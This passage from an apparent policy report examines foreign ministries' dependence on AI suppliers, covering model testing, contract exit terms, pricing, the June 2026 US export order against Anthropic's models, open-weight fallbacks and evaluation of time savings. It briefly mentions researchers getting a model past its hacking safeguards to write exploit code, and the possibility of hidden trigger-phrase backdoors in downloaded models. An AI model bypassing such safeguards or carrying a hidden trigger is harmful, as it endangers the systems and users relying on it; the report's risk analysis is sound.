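Next, the testers need to find out why search got worse. They can rerun the 40 search tasks, this time giving the new model the correct documents directly. If it now passes 36, it can read the documents well enough, and the problem is in finding them. The cause is probably the index or the search terms, and both can be fixed. If it still passes only 21, it handles the documents badly, and the ministry needs a different model for this work.

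With a gateway, the ministry can immediately use the new model for drafting and translation and keep the old one for search until the repair is done. That combination would pass 112 + 37 + 37 = 186 tasks, more than either model alone. If the government has banned the old supplier, the ministry can't do this, but it can temporarily switch off archive search and ask officers to search by hand, which is slower but less dangerous than a search that misses cables without warning.

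A test like this fits into a week. At ten minutes per answer, marking 200 answers takes about 33 hours, or a day for four people. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the testers should repeat at least the search tasks. Software can do most of that marking by checking whether the model found the right cables. The ministry should also set a minimum score for each kind of work before it sees any results. If it had required 34 passes out of 40 in search, a score of 21 would have failed even though drafting had improved.

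### Contract terms that make leaving possible

Engineering can't help if the supplier has the only copy of the ministry's prompts or withdraws a model without warning. For a drafting and search tool, the contract might include these terms:

| Term | Possible wording |
| --- | --- |
| Data and log export | The supplier delivers all prompts, answers, log entries and assistants' instructions every week, in an open format. |
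| Notice of model changes | The supplier gives 90 days' notice before it changes or withdraws a model version, and keeps the old version running until then. |
| Audit rights | The ministry or its auditor may inspect records of model versions, data deletion and subcontractors. |
| Help with transition | After the contract ends, the service continues for up to six months at the old price, and engineers help with the move. |
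| Limits on reuse of data | The supplier does not train models on the ministry's data, and deletes it once the ministry confirms that its own copy works. |

US agencies already have to ask for much of this. Under Memo M-25-22, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, agencies buying AI must protect themselves against lock-in through measures such as knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and transparent pricing. Suppliers may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. The memo also calls for notice before a supplier adds new AI features. It does not cover national security systems. It also leaves the exact wording to each agency, so two agencies can both comply yet differ greatly in how easily they can leave a supplier.

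Later federal terms have put more weight on what models may refuse or say. An executive order of July 2025 on "ideological neutrality" in AI requires contracts for language models to charge the supplier for decommissioning costs if an agency ends the contract because the supplier broke its terms and didn't fix the breach. That would help an agency with a bad supplier, but it wouldn't obviously help one that leaves for its own reasons. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, proposed a standard clause. Under it, the government would own its data, suppliers could not train on that data, and agencies could use a model for any lawful government purpose, which is the wording Anthropic had refused. Such a clause might prevent a similar dispute with suppliers who sign it, but fewer suppliers could be willing to sign, and a ministry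 needs more than one.

The EU's Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch, which probably covers most AI tools that a ministry rents online. Since September 2025, contracts may require no more than two months' notice from a customer who is leaving. The move should then take at most 30 days, or up to seven months if the supplier can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for the switch.

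These rights are strong, but they cover the ministry's data, not the supplier's model. The ministry can take its prompts and logs with it, except for anything that would reveal the supplier's trade secrets. For rented software, the law doesn't guarantee that the next tool will work as well. The Act also exempts largely custom-built services from some of its duties. A foreign ministry that commissions a custom tool may therefore have weaker rights than one that rents an ordinary chatbot, and should write the missing rights into its contract.

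The EU also has model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, which a network of public buyers updated in March 2025. One version covers high-risk systems, and a lighter one covers everything else, including most drafting tools. The clauses deal with documentation, audits and the supplier's use of the buyer's data, but not payment, liability or delivery, so they have to be attached to a full contract. A ministry that adopted only the clauses could audit its supplier but might have no agreed price for six more months of service while it changed suppliers. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* argues for strict interoperability and transferability clauses that take effect when a contract ends.

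As the StateChat case shows, a contractual right to help with transition is useful only if the ministry can still deal with its old supplier. If the ministry's own government has ordered it to stop, it may not be allowed to use the six months it negotiated. This is the best reason for a weekly export, since a right to collect the data at the end is worth much less if the end comes suddenly.

### One dollar a user

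Suppliers have made it very cheap for US agencies to start using their AI tools. Under GSA's OneGov programme, Anthropic offered Claude for $1 per user and Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency. Privacy International argues that such prices entrench the companies in government and shut out smaller rivals that can't afford to match them. Once an agency relies on a supplier's proprietary features, switching to another supplier becomes difficult.

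Suppliers have begun to end their low prices. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports that from the end of October Anthropic replaced its $1 offer with a 40% discount on its normal charge per token, and that OpenAI had made a similar change a month earlier. GSA says this pricing "scales with actual use", but the research firm Gartner objects that it makes costs hard to predict.

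An invented example shows how much the bill can change. Suppose a ministry has 62,000 users, who each use 200,000 tokens a week at a normal price of $5 per million. After the discount, each user costs 60 cents a week, or about $31 a year, and the ministry's annual bill rises from $62,000 to $1.9 million. If 5% of the users then start running agents and use 10 million tokens a week each, the bill rises to about $6.7 million, and those 5% account for more than 70% of it. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, wrote in an August blog post quoted by FedScoop that a few heavy users can turn successful adoption into a budget problem.

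An agency that paid $1 a user under these offers to find out what its staff needed got good value, but building daily work around a temporary price is risky. A ministry can avoid most of that risk by budgeting at the normal price from the start, agreeing a limit on price increases, and working out what switching would cost while the cheap offer still has a year to run.

### When suppliers retire their own models

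Political bans are unusual, but every supplier withdraws old models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and had committed to keeping Claude Sonnet 4.5 only until late September 2026. StateChat could have needed a new model within months even without a political ban. OpenAI had removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks before the State Department switched to it, although developers could still use it.

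Sixty days' notice is enough for a ministry that already has a test set and a gateway, but it leaves little time for one that still has to write its first test, find the owners of several hundred customised assistants and get a security review. Models will keep being retired, so a ministry can use each retirement to prepare for a change that comes without notice. It will learn how long the work takes and which assistants nobody can explain any more.

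A supplier can also update a model without renaming it. The ministry should ask for fixed versions where it can get them and run a small part of the regression test every week to check whether the answers have changed.

### Is a second supplier worth the money?

To keep a second supplier, the ministry has to pay for another subscription, get the supplier through security review, maintain a second set of prompts and run every test twice. More companies also see the ministry's data. If nobody uses the second model for real work, its prompts go out of date and it may fail when it is needed.

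The time a tool saves can be used to estimate roughly when a second supplier is worth paying for. Smith reports that regular StateChat users estimated savings of 1.6 hours a week for each task they used it for. If 10,000 weekly users each had one such task and an hour were worth $60, the tool would save $960,000 worth of time a week. A second supplier that shortened a forced change by ten weeks would then save $9.6 million if the change happened. At $600,000 a year, that supplier would pay for itself if the chance of a forced change were above about 6% a year.

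That probably overstates the benefit of a second supplier. The survey was voluntary, and the department says its results don't support statistical inference. Staff who lost StateChat could also do some of the work in Gemini. If the real loss were half as large, the break-even chance would be about 12%. StateChat went through one forced change in its first two years or so. That is too little to estimate a rate from, but it makes 12% seem plausible.

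A second supplier is harder to justify for a small ministry. With 300 weekly users, ten lost weeks would cost $288,000 on the same assumptions, so even a second supplier costing only $100,000 a year would be worthwhile only if the ministry expected a forced change about every three years. It would do better to keep control of its prompts, tests and logs, which costs little, and accept a few weeks of manual work if it is forced to change. Small states could also share the expense by setting up something similar to GSA's USAi platform, which, according to Privacy International, gives US agencies access to several suppliers' models under one agreement, in place of separate contracts and security reviews.

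A large ministry can give its second supplier a share of the ordinary work, perhaps all translation from two or three languages. The prompts written for that supplier's model then stay current, staff learn what mistakes it tends to make, and the main supplier faces an active competitor when its contract comes up for renewal. The two suppliers should run in different clouds, since a failure at a shared cloud provider would stop both.

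## What if a foreign government can cut off the tool?

If two suppliers are both American, the US government can order both to stop on the same day, even if they run in different clouds. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners who defend computer systems.

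On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to two of its AI models anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

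Americans could legally have kept using the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore suspended both models for all users. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified suspending access to Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that every other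 model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company had a commercial interest in that result, although other researchers could check it.

The government's fullest public account came from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau. He told a congressional committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and that a letter of this kind doesn't need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department therefore had no formal say, though its embassies then had to deal with the allies' reaction.

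The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, all of them American according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 came back the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised in return to look for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models.

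### Did any public body lose a tool?

No foreign ministry appears to have said publicly that it lost a tool because of the order. This isn't surprising, because the models had been out for three days, which is hardly long enough for a ministry to finish a security review, let alone rely on them for daily work.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is the public body mentioned most often, but accounts of what it lost conflict. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the organisations that had access and lost it. But Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes only an offer, with the two sides still working out how to make access secure. Chatham House also writes of an offer that the EU lost within days. ENISA therefore probably lost the offer before it had a working tool.

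AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, ten weeks after the order ended. The security arrangements may account for much of that delay. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models by then, so having a second supplier helped, even though that supplier was also American.

Being a close ally didn't get Britain an exemption from the ban. The prime minister's office spent the weekend asking the White House for one and heard that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, which relies on an unnamed source. Some of Anthropic's earliest testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept an older preview of Mythos throughout, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin,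 2026).

The export order did not cause every loss of access that summer. Parts of the US National Security Agency also lost Mythos 5 in June, but *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links this to the Pentagon's separate dispute with the company. In September, with no order in force, Anthropic reportedly declined to give Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, although similar American bodies received it (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*). A foreign customer can lose access because of a government, a company, or a company trying to stay on good terms with a government, and may never learn which of these was the cause.

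### A kill switch or an exaggeration?

Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026) quotes Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that "the US holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies". Aura Salla, another member, objected to building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight.

The State Department responded on 16 July by cabling talking points to its diplomats worldwide. It called the idea of a kill switch "exaggerated" and argued that pausing narrow uses of a technology, or asking for 30 days of tests before a release, is not one. It told diplomats to promote American AI as the best available and to describe building rival systems from the ground up as a waste of time and resources.

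By the time The Jerusalem Post published *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*, a later version of the Reuters report, the department had responded to questions by pointing to an essay by Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg (2026) argues that a country that rebuilds technology that exists elsewhere will stay a generation behind. He compares it to a company that copies an existing product and loses its profits because a hundred rivals sell the same thing.

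The department has a point about the scale of the episode. The order affected two new models for 18 days, and customers could fall back on older ones. Officials also couldn't switch the models off themselves, because Anthropic had to do it. A columnist in IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* also rejects the kill-switch label but objects that the order sorted people by nationality rather than threat. For example, it shut out a French engineer who protects a power grid but not an American criminal.

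But neither of the cable's examples describes what happened in June, and the cable doesn't mention the order or Anthropic. The order applied to models already on the market, not to testing before release, and it covered every use by every foreigner. There was no button, but a letter threatening prosecution had the same effect within hours. Kessler also told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

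It's not clear that the order was lawful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company has exported anything when somebody abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to model access unprecedented. A court might eventually decide that answering a prompt is not an export, but a ministry whose tool had stopped on 12 June would still have had to work without it for the following weeks.

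Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Reuters that he sympathised with the safety concerns behind the order. But he thought the administration had made the department's pitch hard to sell by using tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as rivals. The department also knew from experience how quickly it could lose access to a model, because the US president had ordered it to stop using Claude and StateChat had lost the model in about a week.

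Helberg's argument works well against a small state training a leading model from scratch, which would cost far more than a foreign ministry's whole budget. But a ministry that wants a backup for drafting and translation can download a model that somebody else has already paid to train, so the argument is weaker in that case.

### The court that left Microsoft and the ministry that returned

Governments worried about depending on foreign software long before they used language models. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

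Microsoft, by contrast, maintained that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of Khan, the sanctioned official. Both versions may be accurate, since the court could keep its service while one man lost his account. Who decided to disconnect Khan remains disputed. The case shows that an outside government can disrupt an institution without shutting it down entirely. A foreign ministry would have a serious problem if its chief negotiator lost email access the night before a summit, even if everybody else's account worked.

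In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk. openDesk is a package of open-source programs for email, documents, chat and video calls, put together by a company that the German federal government owns. Another state or company can run it on its own servers, so no single supplier can withdraw it. A court that uses openDesk would still need to choose an AI tool separately, because openDesk isn't a language model.

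Germany's Federal Foreign Office had tried something similar in the early 2000s, when it began moving its servers, and later its desktop computers, to the open-source operating system Linux. A former head of its IT claimed in 2008 that each desktop cost about €1,000 a year, against more than €3,000 in other ministries.

The Foreign Office then went back to Windows. In 2011 the government told parliament that staff had complained about missing functions and trouble exchanging files, and that adapting printers and scanners had taken more work than expected. Supporters of free software disputed the government's reasoning on costs. No foreign power had cut anything off, and the daily problems with Linux outweighed a risk that had never materialised.

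A language model may be easier to replace than an operating system. If a ministry puts its own model behind the existing chat window, staff don't have to learn a new interface, but they will still notice if the drafts get worse.

### Where the dependence lies

An AI tool depends on several layers of technology, and a ministry can be independent in one layer but still exposed in another. For each layer, the table shows what someone could do if they controlled it or could give orders to the company that does.

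| Layer | Cut off | Read | Alter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented model | At once, as in June | Prompts and answers while the supplier holds them | Model versions, filters and refusals |
| Cloud | Everything that runs there, possibly including the archive and the log | Stored files, unless only the ministry has the keys | In principle anything, since the provider runs the machines |
| Chips | New deliveries, repairs and updates, but not chips already in use | Only through a hidden flaw | Only through a hidden flaw or a bad update |
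| Office software | Online mail and files at once; installed programs usually keep working for a time | Mail and documents stored online | Features and settings |
| Identity system (which checks who is logging in) | Every login, even to tools that still work | Who logs in, when and to what | Permissions, or a new account in an official's name |

Somebody secretly reading a foreign ministry's prompts may do more harm than cutting off its tool. Officials notice within minutes when a tool stops, but they may never learn that their prompts have been read. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 customers for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid legal order demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. Renting space in an American company's data centre in Frankfurt therefore doesn't fully protect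 a ministry's prompts.

Encryption protects stored files if only the ministry has the keys, but a model needs readable text to work with. Some cloud chips can process data in a sealed area that the provider's staff can't easily look into. This reduces the risk, but the ministry then has to trust whoever designed the sealed area.

The June episode also led to a change in how the tool works. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the US government on a new filter for it. The filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. A foreign government had therefore influenced what the model would do for users around the world. A diplomat drafting a cable would probably never trigger a filter against hacking, but a future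 filter might concern sanctions evasion or weapons, which diplomats write about every day.

The login system is easy to overlook. Suppose a ministry runs a translation tool in its own data centre, as France does with DiploIA, but staff log in with accounts from a foreign cloud company. If that company has to close the accounts, staff can't reach the tool, even though it is still running. A separate emergency login is an inexpensive precaution.

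A cutoff of chips would disrupt the ministry's work more slowly than a cutoff at any other layer. If a supplier country stopped exports, the ministry could keep using its existing chips for years, which would give it time to react. South Korea's test of a Korean chip therefore addresses a real dependence, but a less urgent one than dependence on a rented model or a login.

### Two suppliers and one order

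Some invented numbers show how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose a ministry has two American suppliers, and each is unavailable 2% of the time for unrelated technical reasons. The chance that both are down at a given moment is:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

That is about three and a half hours a year. Now suppose that there is also a 1% chance at any moment that a government order is blocking both. The two are then down together if the order is in force, or if it isn't and both have failed anyway:

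0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0104, or 1.04%

The ministry now has neither supplier for about 91 hours a year on average, 26 times as long. In practice, it would have years with no order and then a long interruption. An 18-day order like the one in June, issued once every five years, would be in force about 1% of the time.

The ministry could try to improve this in several ways:

| Arrangement | Nothing available | Hours a year |
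| --- | --- | --- |
| Two American suppliers, no order possible | 0.04% | 3.5 |
| Two American suppliers, 1% chance of an order | 1.04% | 91 |
| Three American suppliers, 1% chance of an order | 1.00% | 88 |
| One American supplier and the ministry's own model, which is down 5% of the time | 0.15% | 13 |

The ministry's own model saves 78 hours a year, compared with three for the third American supplier. It saves more because the order doesn't affect it, even though it breaks down more than twice as often as the commercial models.

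The 1% is a guess and may be too high. The order in June applied only to Anthropic and left its older models running, so a ministry with a flexible tool could have kept working without interruption. But that same month, OpenAI restricted its own new model, GPT-5.6, writing that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies.

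The limits on GPT-5.6 ended in July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission and said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI's customers kept the models they already had, so a ministry would have had to wait for the new model but would not have lost service. But one government influenced access to the newest models of two leading suppliers within a month, so anyone who multiplies the suppliers' failure rates as if they were independent will underestimate the chance of both failing at once.

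### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second foreign supplier | Technical failures, price rises, a dispute with one company | An order from the same government, unless the supplier is from another country | Second contract, security review and set of tests |
| Open-weight model on the ministry's own computers | Remote cut-off and reading of prompts | Dependence on foreign chips, and whatever the developer trained into the model | Engineers and equipment |
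| National or European supplier | Puts the company under the ministry's own law or an ally's | Chips and often the cloud; few suppliers to choose from | Possibly weaker models or higher prices |
| Shared allied service | Makes independence affordable for small states | Dependence on the partners | Agreement on money, access and secrecy |

An **open-weight model** gives the most protection against a cut-off, because a supplier can't recall a model file that the ministry has already copied. The ministry runs the model on its own server, connects it to its search system and lets staff use it through the usual chat window. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs 500 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves room for the text that users are working on.

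Staff account for most of the cost. Suppose a ministry buys two such servers at $400,000 each, puts them in different buildings and replaces them after four years. The servers then cost $200,000 a year. Power and space add $100,000, and five engineers to keep the system running and secure add $700,000, bringing the total to $1 million a year. That is $200 per user with 5,000 users but more than $3,300 with 300, which a small ministry would find hard to justify for a standby system.

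The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. That gap may not matter much for drafting cables. When StateChat lost Claude, the State Department switched to GPT-4.1, which was already more than ten months old, and thought it good enough for tens of thousands of staff. A ministry that used a good open-weight model today would probably give up less capability than the department did.

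The evidence from June supports the same conclusion, although it concerns hacking rather than diplomacy. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and write the same exploit code. At the start of July, Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reported that a Chinese model had matched a top American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks. Neither result shows whether such a model can preserve the difference between "could look at" and "prepared to", so the ministry has to run its own tests before it relies on one.

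Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If the ministry runs one on its own computers with no outside connection, the developer can't switch it off or read the prompts, but the developer's training still affects the answers. Bladon and Bent found that post-training usually shifts a model towards its developer's country. A European diplomat would most need to notice this shift when reading a Chinese model's summary of Taiwanese politics. A developer could also have trained a model to behave differently when a certain phrase appears, and nobody has a reliable way to rule this out. Ministries that can't accept these risks can choose American or French open-weight models, though the quality may be somewhat lower. A ministry that had already downloaded an American model could, at least technically, keep running it after an export order.

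A **European supplier** understandably appeals to politicians. French leaders responded to the June order by calling for faster support for Mistral, the French AI company. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that France cited the episode when it announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier. A domestic supplier is under the control of France's own government. An Estonian or Portuguese ministry that buys from Mistral still depends on a foreign government, though one bound by the same EU law. If Mistral runs its service on an American cloud, an order from Washington could still stop it.

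A **shared service** would spread the fixed costs. If ten ministries with 300 users each split the $1 million, the cost would be about $330 per user per year. But foreign ministries also negotiate against one another. Two EU members that work together on sanctions may be rivals over fishing quotas, and neither will want its prompts on a server the other helps to run. The partners would also have to agree on what happens if one leaves the alliance or elects a government the rest don't trust. They could avoid much of this difficulty by sharing the software, the test tasks and the engineers' advice while each keeps its own server, but then they would save less.

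A large ministry could combine these options, using a leading foreign model for ordinary work and its own open-weight model for its most sensitive texts. If officers use the ministry's model every week, the engineers will hear about its faults before an emergency, and it will have been tried on real cables. The ministry should also occasionally block the foreign provider's service for a day, including its logins, to find out what else stops working. And it should spend money on making its own model pleasant to use, since the German Foreign Office gave up its independence because of problems with printers and file formats.

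## When should a ministry stop using an AI tool?

When a foreign government orders a tool shut off, a ministry loses access whether or not the tool works. A ministry must also be able to stop using a tool that doesn't help enough. This is harder, because nobody outside the ministry forces the decision and often nobody inside is responsible for making it.

### What a ministry needs before it can end a use

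Ending the use of an AI tool that doesn't work is arguably a sign of a mature ministry, because doing so for good reasons requires good management. The ministry needs a stated purpose for the tool, such as faster replies to other governments' letters, and a baseline of how long replies took before the tool arrived. Somebody then has to measure reply times again, and somebody with authority has to act on the result. If any of this is missing, the ministry will probably keep the tool by default, and its continued use is no evidence that it works. Officials who have announced a tool to the press also have a reason to keep it, because cancelling it looks like a failure.

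The US State Department came close to this standard in its records work. *State AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that before AI, the department had 267 full-time staff working on freedom-of-information requests, spent $65 million a year on them and took 190 days on average to process one. With that baseline, anyone could see if requests still took 190 days after a year with AI. The department began with a small pilot whose first phase only examined where AI might be feasible. The pilot's lessons included setting clear objectives and metrics, and failing fast.

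A separate pilot on declassifying cables directly compared a model with human reviewers. Staff trained the model on earlier human decisions and ran thousands of records through it between October 2022 and January 2023. The Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department* reports that the model's decisions were 97% as accurate as manual review, that it cut staff time by around 60%, and that it cost $400,000 to develop. The 97% figure doesn't show which mistakes the model made, and releasing one informant's name is worse than withholding ten harmless cables. Still, the comparison gave officials some evidence for deciding whether to keep using the model.

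StateChat had a vaguer purpose. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI* says the money would let staff "rapidly filter insights" from the department's data, but doesn't say how long this took before. According to Nextgov, the department's playbook advises agencies to scale the pilots that show value and to define when beta testing ends. That advice covers when to expand a tool's use, but not when to withdraw it. Smith lists the playbook's seven stages, from groundwork to an impact assessment of six to eight weeks, and none is retirement. The assessment also came after a year of department-wide use, when it was too late to measure a baseline.

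### Bjola's exit points

In January 2020, before ChatGPT was released, Corneliu Bjola, who studies digital diplomacy at Oxford, described "exit points" for AI in foreign ministries, meaning conditions that could lead a ministry to slow its adoption of AI or abandon it. *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bjola, 2020) sets these beside the "entry points" at which ministries were likely to adopt AI.

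Some of these conditions concern the technology. Hackers might compromise a system, or ministers might find it politically impossible to defend decisions that nobody could explain. Costs might stay high compared with the benefits, which would matter most to small states with other uses for the money. Other conditions come from outside the ministry. An AI arms race could lead governments to restrict civilian uses, including diplomatic ones. Bjola thought diplomats might try to contain or even sabotage AI if it made their work easy to watch.

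Bjola was right to warn about defence. StateChat lost Claude because of a dispute over military contracts, and the export order of June 2026 was based on a security risk unrelated to diplomacy. Bjola also wondered whether AI might stagnate again, which it has not.

These exit points are predictions of when ministries might lose faith in AI as a whole. An official in charge of one translation tool can't use them to decide what result should end its use until somebody turns a condition like "costs stay high" into a number and a date.

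### The case for patience

A ministry that stops too readily will abandon tools that were about to become useful. StateChat's first prototype couldn't search cables, which is probably the function that matters most to diplomats. An evaluator who judged it then would have seen a secure but ordinary chatbot, and might have ended it before cable search was added.

Evaluations also go out of date quickly. Britain's Department for Business and Trade tried Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024 and published its findings in August 2025, when the product on sale was already different. Even a small gain can add up. The Foreign Service Journal cites a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which AI users saved 5.4% of their time, and argues that the State Department could use the time saved to reduce backlogs and overtime.

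The decision to stop using a tool isn't always careful. An official may stop using it because a newspaper reported one embarrassing error, because a new minister wants to cancel the previous minister's projects, or because of a political dispute like the one over Claude.

These are good reasons to retest a tool before ending its use for good, and to keep the prompts and test tasks for trying a later version. They are weaker reasons to keep using a failing tool in the meantime. "The next model will fix it" is often true, but a supplier can say it every year, so the ministry should write down the date by which it expects the improvement. Waiting for a mediocre tool that tidies up meeting notes to improve wastes some money, but a tool that mistranslates other governments' offers can do serious damage in a week.

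### How much time does StateChat save?

The Technology Modernization Fund gives several figures for StateChat's benefits. Users report saving two hours a week on average, the tool saves 20,000 hours a week across its top uses, and the fund projects nearly 2 million hours in 2026, worth $94 million. It also counts 62,000 users. The figures imply very different weekly totals:

| Basis | Hours saved a week |
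| --- | --- |
| Two hours for each of 62,000 users | 124,000 |
| 2 million hours a year, divided by 52 | about 38,500 |
| The total for the top uses | 20,000 |
| Two hours for each of the 2,706 people whose survey answers the department could analyse | about 5,400 |

Most likely, the two hours apply to regular users, and the 62,000 includes everybody who has ever used the tool. In March 2025, when StateChat had about 10,000 users a week, the department's John Silson told FedScoop that it saved between 20,000 and 30,000 hours a week. Two hours for each of those users comes to 20,000, the low end of his estimate. At that rate, saving 2 million hours would take about 19,000 regular users, which is plausible for 2026, but the fund doesn't explain its calculation.

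According to Smith, 3,700 employees started the impact assessment's survey, and 2,706 gave enough answers to analyse. The average saving was 1.6 hours a week per task, so someone who used StateChat for two tasks could report more than three hours. At that average, the 20,000 hours correspond to 12,500 pairs of one user and one task. This is compatible with the first explanation but doesn't confirm it.

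Staff chose whether to answer, which is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The US General Services Administration could compare a survey with usage data when it studied its own chatbot. It found that 3,959 employees used the tool in its first five weeks, with a median of six prompts each, and that frequent users were more likely to answer the survey.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 of StateChat's users each save two hours a week and the other 52,000 each save six minutes. Together they save 25,200 hours a week. If nine out of ten survey respondents come from the first group, the survey average is 1.81 hours, even if everyone answers honestly. Multiplying that average by all 62,000 users gives about 112,000 hours, more than four times the true total.

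People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers did real tasks with and without AI. They believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI models have improved greatly since, and writing cables differs from writing code, so the slowdown is weak evidence about StateChat today. But the error of almost 40 percentage points is a reason to time people instead of asking them how much time a tool saves.

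In the StateChat survey, 90% of regular users reported saving time. Those who reported no savings blamed the quality of the answers, weak links to other systems and the time they spent verifying what the tool wrote. Some of them may be the department's most careful officers. A user who sends the draft without opening the sources saves more time, and that counts as a better result in the survey.

Self-reported time savings can show that many people like a tool and which tasks they find it useful for, but not how many hours a ministry has gained, whether the work was as good, or what people did with the time. Calculating savings with a formula instead of a survey doesn't solve this. The US public health agency, the CDC, credits its chatbot with saving 5,500 hours on one analysis of grant reports. It bases its estimates partly on industry benchmarks for time savings, so the estimates will be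 too high if the benchmarks are.

The dollar value is even less certain. StateChat's $94 million comes to about $47 for each hour saved. In October 2026, *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reported another $17.3 million from the Technology Modernization Fund for AI agents at the State Department, which will support the help desk, research and scenario planning. The fund expects the agents to save more than 100,000 hours a year once fully operational, and it values the time saved at about $15 million in the first year and $20 million in the second. At 100,000 hours, $20 million is $200 an hour. At StateChat's rate of $47, those hours would be worth $4.7 million a year, and the investment would take nearly four years to pay back instead of a little over one. The agents may save well over 100,000 hours, but they would have to save about 425,000 to justify $20 million at the lower rate. A person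 will also review every automated decision, and the time this takes should be subtracted from the hours saved.

### A British trial that checked the claims

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is more informative because its evaluators did more than ask people. The department gave staff 1,000 licences for three months, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen employees. Users kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. About a third returned the diary.

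The evaluators then corrected the diaries for work that Copilot had created. They counted the time spent as a loss if the user threw away the output or did the task only because Copilot was there. For example, someone who spent 20 minutes generating a picture for a presentation that didn't need one was recorded as losing 20 minutes, even if they had claimed to save an hour. This rule is strict, since a summary that nobody would otherwise have had time to write may still be worth having.

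They also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. The table shows the average hours saved per task in the diaries, then the time in minutes and accuracy scores (out of five) in the observed sessions.

| Task | Diary | Diary, corrected | With Copilot | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
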